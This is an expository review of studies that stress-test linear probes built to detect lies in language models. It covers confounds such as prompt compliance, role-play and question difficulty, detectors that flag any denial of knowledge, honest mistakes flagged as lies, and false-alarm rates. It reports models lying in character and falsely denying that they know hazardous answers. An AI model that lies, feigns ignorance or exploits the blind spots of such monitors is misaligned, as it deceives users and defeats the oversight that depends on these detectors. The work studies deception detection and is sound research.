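Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight published probes and a new one on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first compared false answers from these characters with true answers from the ordinary assistant. Because the prompt alone is enough to predict the label in that test, they also compared false and true answers that both followed the character's prompt.

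In another test, the true answer always breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer always follows it. For example, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives the AUROCs of six of the probes for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training examples | What differed besides deception | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
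|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact after orders to be honest or dishonest | Instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be truthful | Scenario and reply | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Orders to lie or be honest, then "Did you lie?" | Instruction and both replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | Agreement with the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
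| True and false statements | Likelihood of the statement | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer falsely | Link with likelihood and compliance weakened | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below chance when the prompts matched, so their success with separate prompts must have depended heavily on the prompt. The compliance test was harder still. Jayabahu points out that when two labels are exact opposites, a probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1, so the probe that scored 0.032 for truth scored 0.968 for compliance.

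The last row shows results for the new probe. Its training set includes questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so obeying the prompt is no longer correlated with telling the truth. As the researchers acknowledge, the compliance result partly tests what they trained the probe to do. The result on matched prompts is stronger evidence because the training data contained no such characters. The probe also scored at least 0.900 on two Gemma models in both character tests.

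A lie-detection probe that passes tests for some confounds may still have others that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar tests but only 0.171 on matched prompts, so some other confound must have affected it.

The new probe does not detect intent either. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even when the model is openly playing a character. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user regardless of why the model gives it. Smith and colleagues disagree that such cases are good examples of deception. When Gemini played a secret agent lying to the president, it described its own posture and expression in the style of a novel, which suggests it was treating the prompt as fiction.

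In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that two existing deception probes often flagged responses that resemble deception on the surface but should count as honest, such as sarcasm and role-play.

### A true and a false "I do not know"

In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues studied lies that can have the same wording as honest answers. The benchmark Liars' Bench includes prompts asking models whether they know the answers to hazardous questions. A model's denial is a lie if it has given the answer elsewhere, but the same sentence is honest if the model doesn't know the answer.

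One of their detectors compares roles that falsely deny knowledge with honest roles. On Llama-3.3-70B it had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. But it was detecting denials, whether or not they were lies. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, and almost none of the answers that claimed knowledge. Its balanced accuracy was still high because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

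Al Zami and colleagues then compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which read "I do not know the answer." Their three main role-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. These scores fall within the usual range for random directions in the hidden state, which extends up to 0.733 because the lies and honest replies answered different questions.

They also built a knowledge direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.793 on the identical replies. The corresponding test exceeded the random range on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

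The knowledge direction contrasts easy questions with impossible ones, so it may well be a difficulty probe. That isn't necessarily a flaw here, because a denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Difficulty is therefore part of the target, as it is for a correctness probe. But the questions also differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell the easy ones from the impossible ones 95% of the time. In a second set with matched pairs, its accuracy was 86%.

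### An honest mistake flagged as a lie

For ordinary factual answers, difficulty has the opposite effect. Suppose a user asks a model where an obscure official was born. The model finds Leeds and York about equally plausible and wrongly answers Leeds. But it does not believe the answer is false and is not trying to mislead anyone.

Now suppose that a probe learned to detect lies from easy questions, where truthful answers took little effort and lies took more. Its score measures only the conflict between possible answers. Easy truthful answers average 0, lies average 3, and scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The official's birthplace also produces a conflict of 3. If the probe flags every score above 2, 1,000 answers might look like this:

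| Answer | Number | Average score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to an easy question | 900 | 0 | 21 |
| Honest mistake on a hard question | 80 | 3 | 67 |
| Lie about an easy question | 20 | 3 | 17 |

Of the 105 flagged answers, 17 are lies and 67 are honest mistakes. The probe can't distinguish these two groups at all, yet its AUROC for lies against all honest answers is 0.94, because most honest answers are easy. On a test set without hard questions, the AUROC would be 0.98.

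Tests of lie detectors can leave out honest mistakes. Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the ordinary assistant answered wrongly. This makes the labels more reliable, because the remaining false answers contradict something the model can state correctly. But the false answers in the test are then the same ones the model believes are false, so even the new probe's high scores don't show how often it would flag an honest mistake.

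Researchers could add a group of honest mistakes and report how often the probe flags them. They could also compare honest mistakes with lies about equally difficult questions. A model can lie about a hard question if it knows the answer, so lying need not correlate with difficulty.

### When a confounded score is still useful

Lee and colleagues compare their decoder to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone rather than pregnancy. The test works well in the general population, where a high level nearly always means pregnancy, but badly among people with certain cancers that raise the same hormone. A lie detector that responds to effort or role-play could similarly be useful wherever these reliably accompany lying.

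The denial detector flagged about 122 of the 139 lies and 128 honest denials. A reviewer who read only the flagged replies would see about 250 instead of 2,139, and nearly half of those would be lies. If honest denials rose from 7% to half of all honest answers, the same detector would flag 48% of honest answers instead of about 6%.

Natarajan and colleagues make a related argument for designing probes for a known setting. On questions that pressure a model to contradict facts it has learned, their standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. They picked the second probe after seeing the results, but in a separate test with 16 types of deception specified in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one on 12.

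Instruction-pair probes can also detect realistic lies. Al Zami and colleagues tested one on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that Llama had written under unfamiliar prompts, and it scored 0.971. The corresponding probe for Gemma scored 0.932 on Gemma's own answers. Such a probe is useful when the prompts and honest answers are similar to these, even if it partly detects the role the model is playing.

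A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold on each dataset to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies. The problem is worse when lies are rare. Farah and colleagues describe a brain-scan test that detected everyone who had committed a mock crime but also flagged 67% of the innocent. If one person in 101 were lying, that test would flag the liar and 67 honest people.

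A confounded score must also outperform simpler methods to be worth measuring. In the hazardous-question test, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916. A text search for phrases such as "I do not know" would therefore work about as well as a detector of denials.
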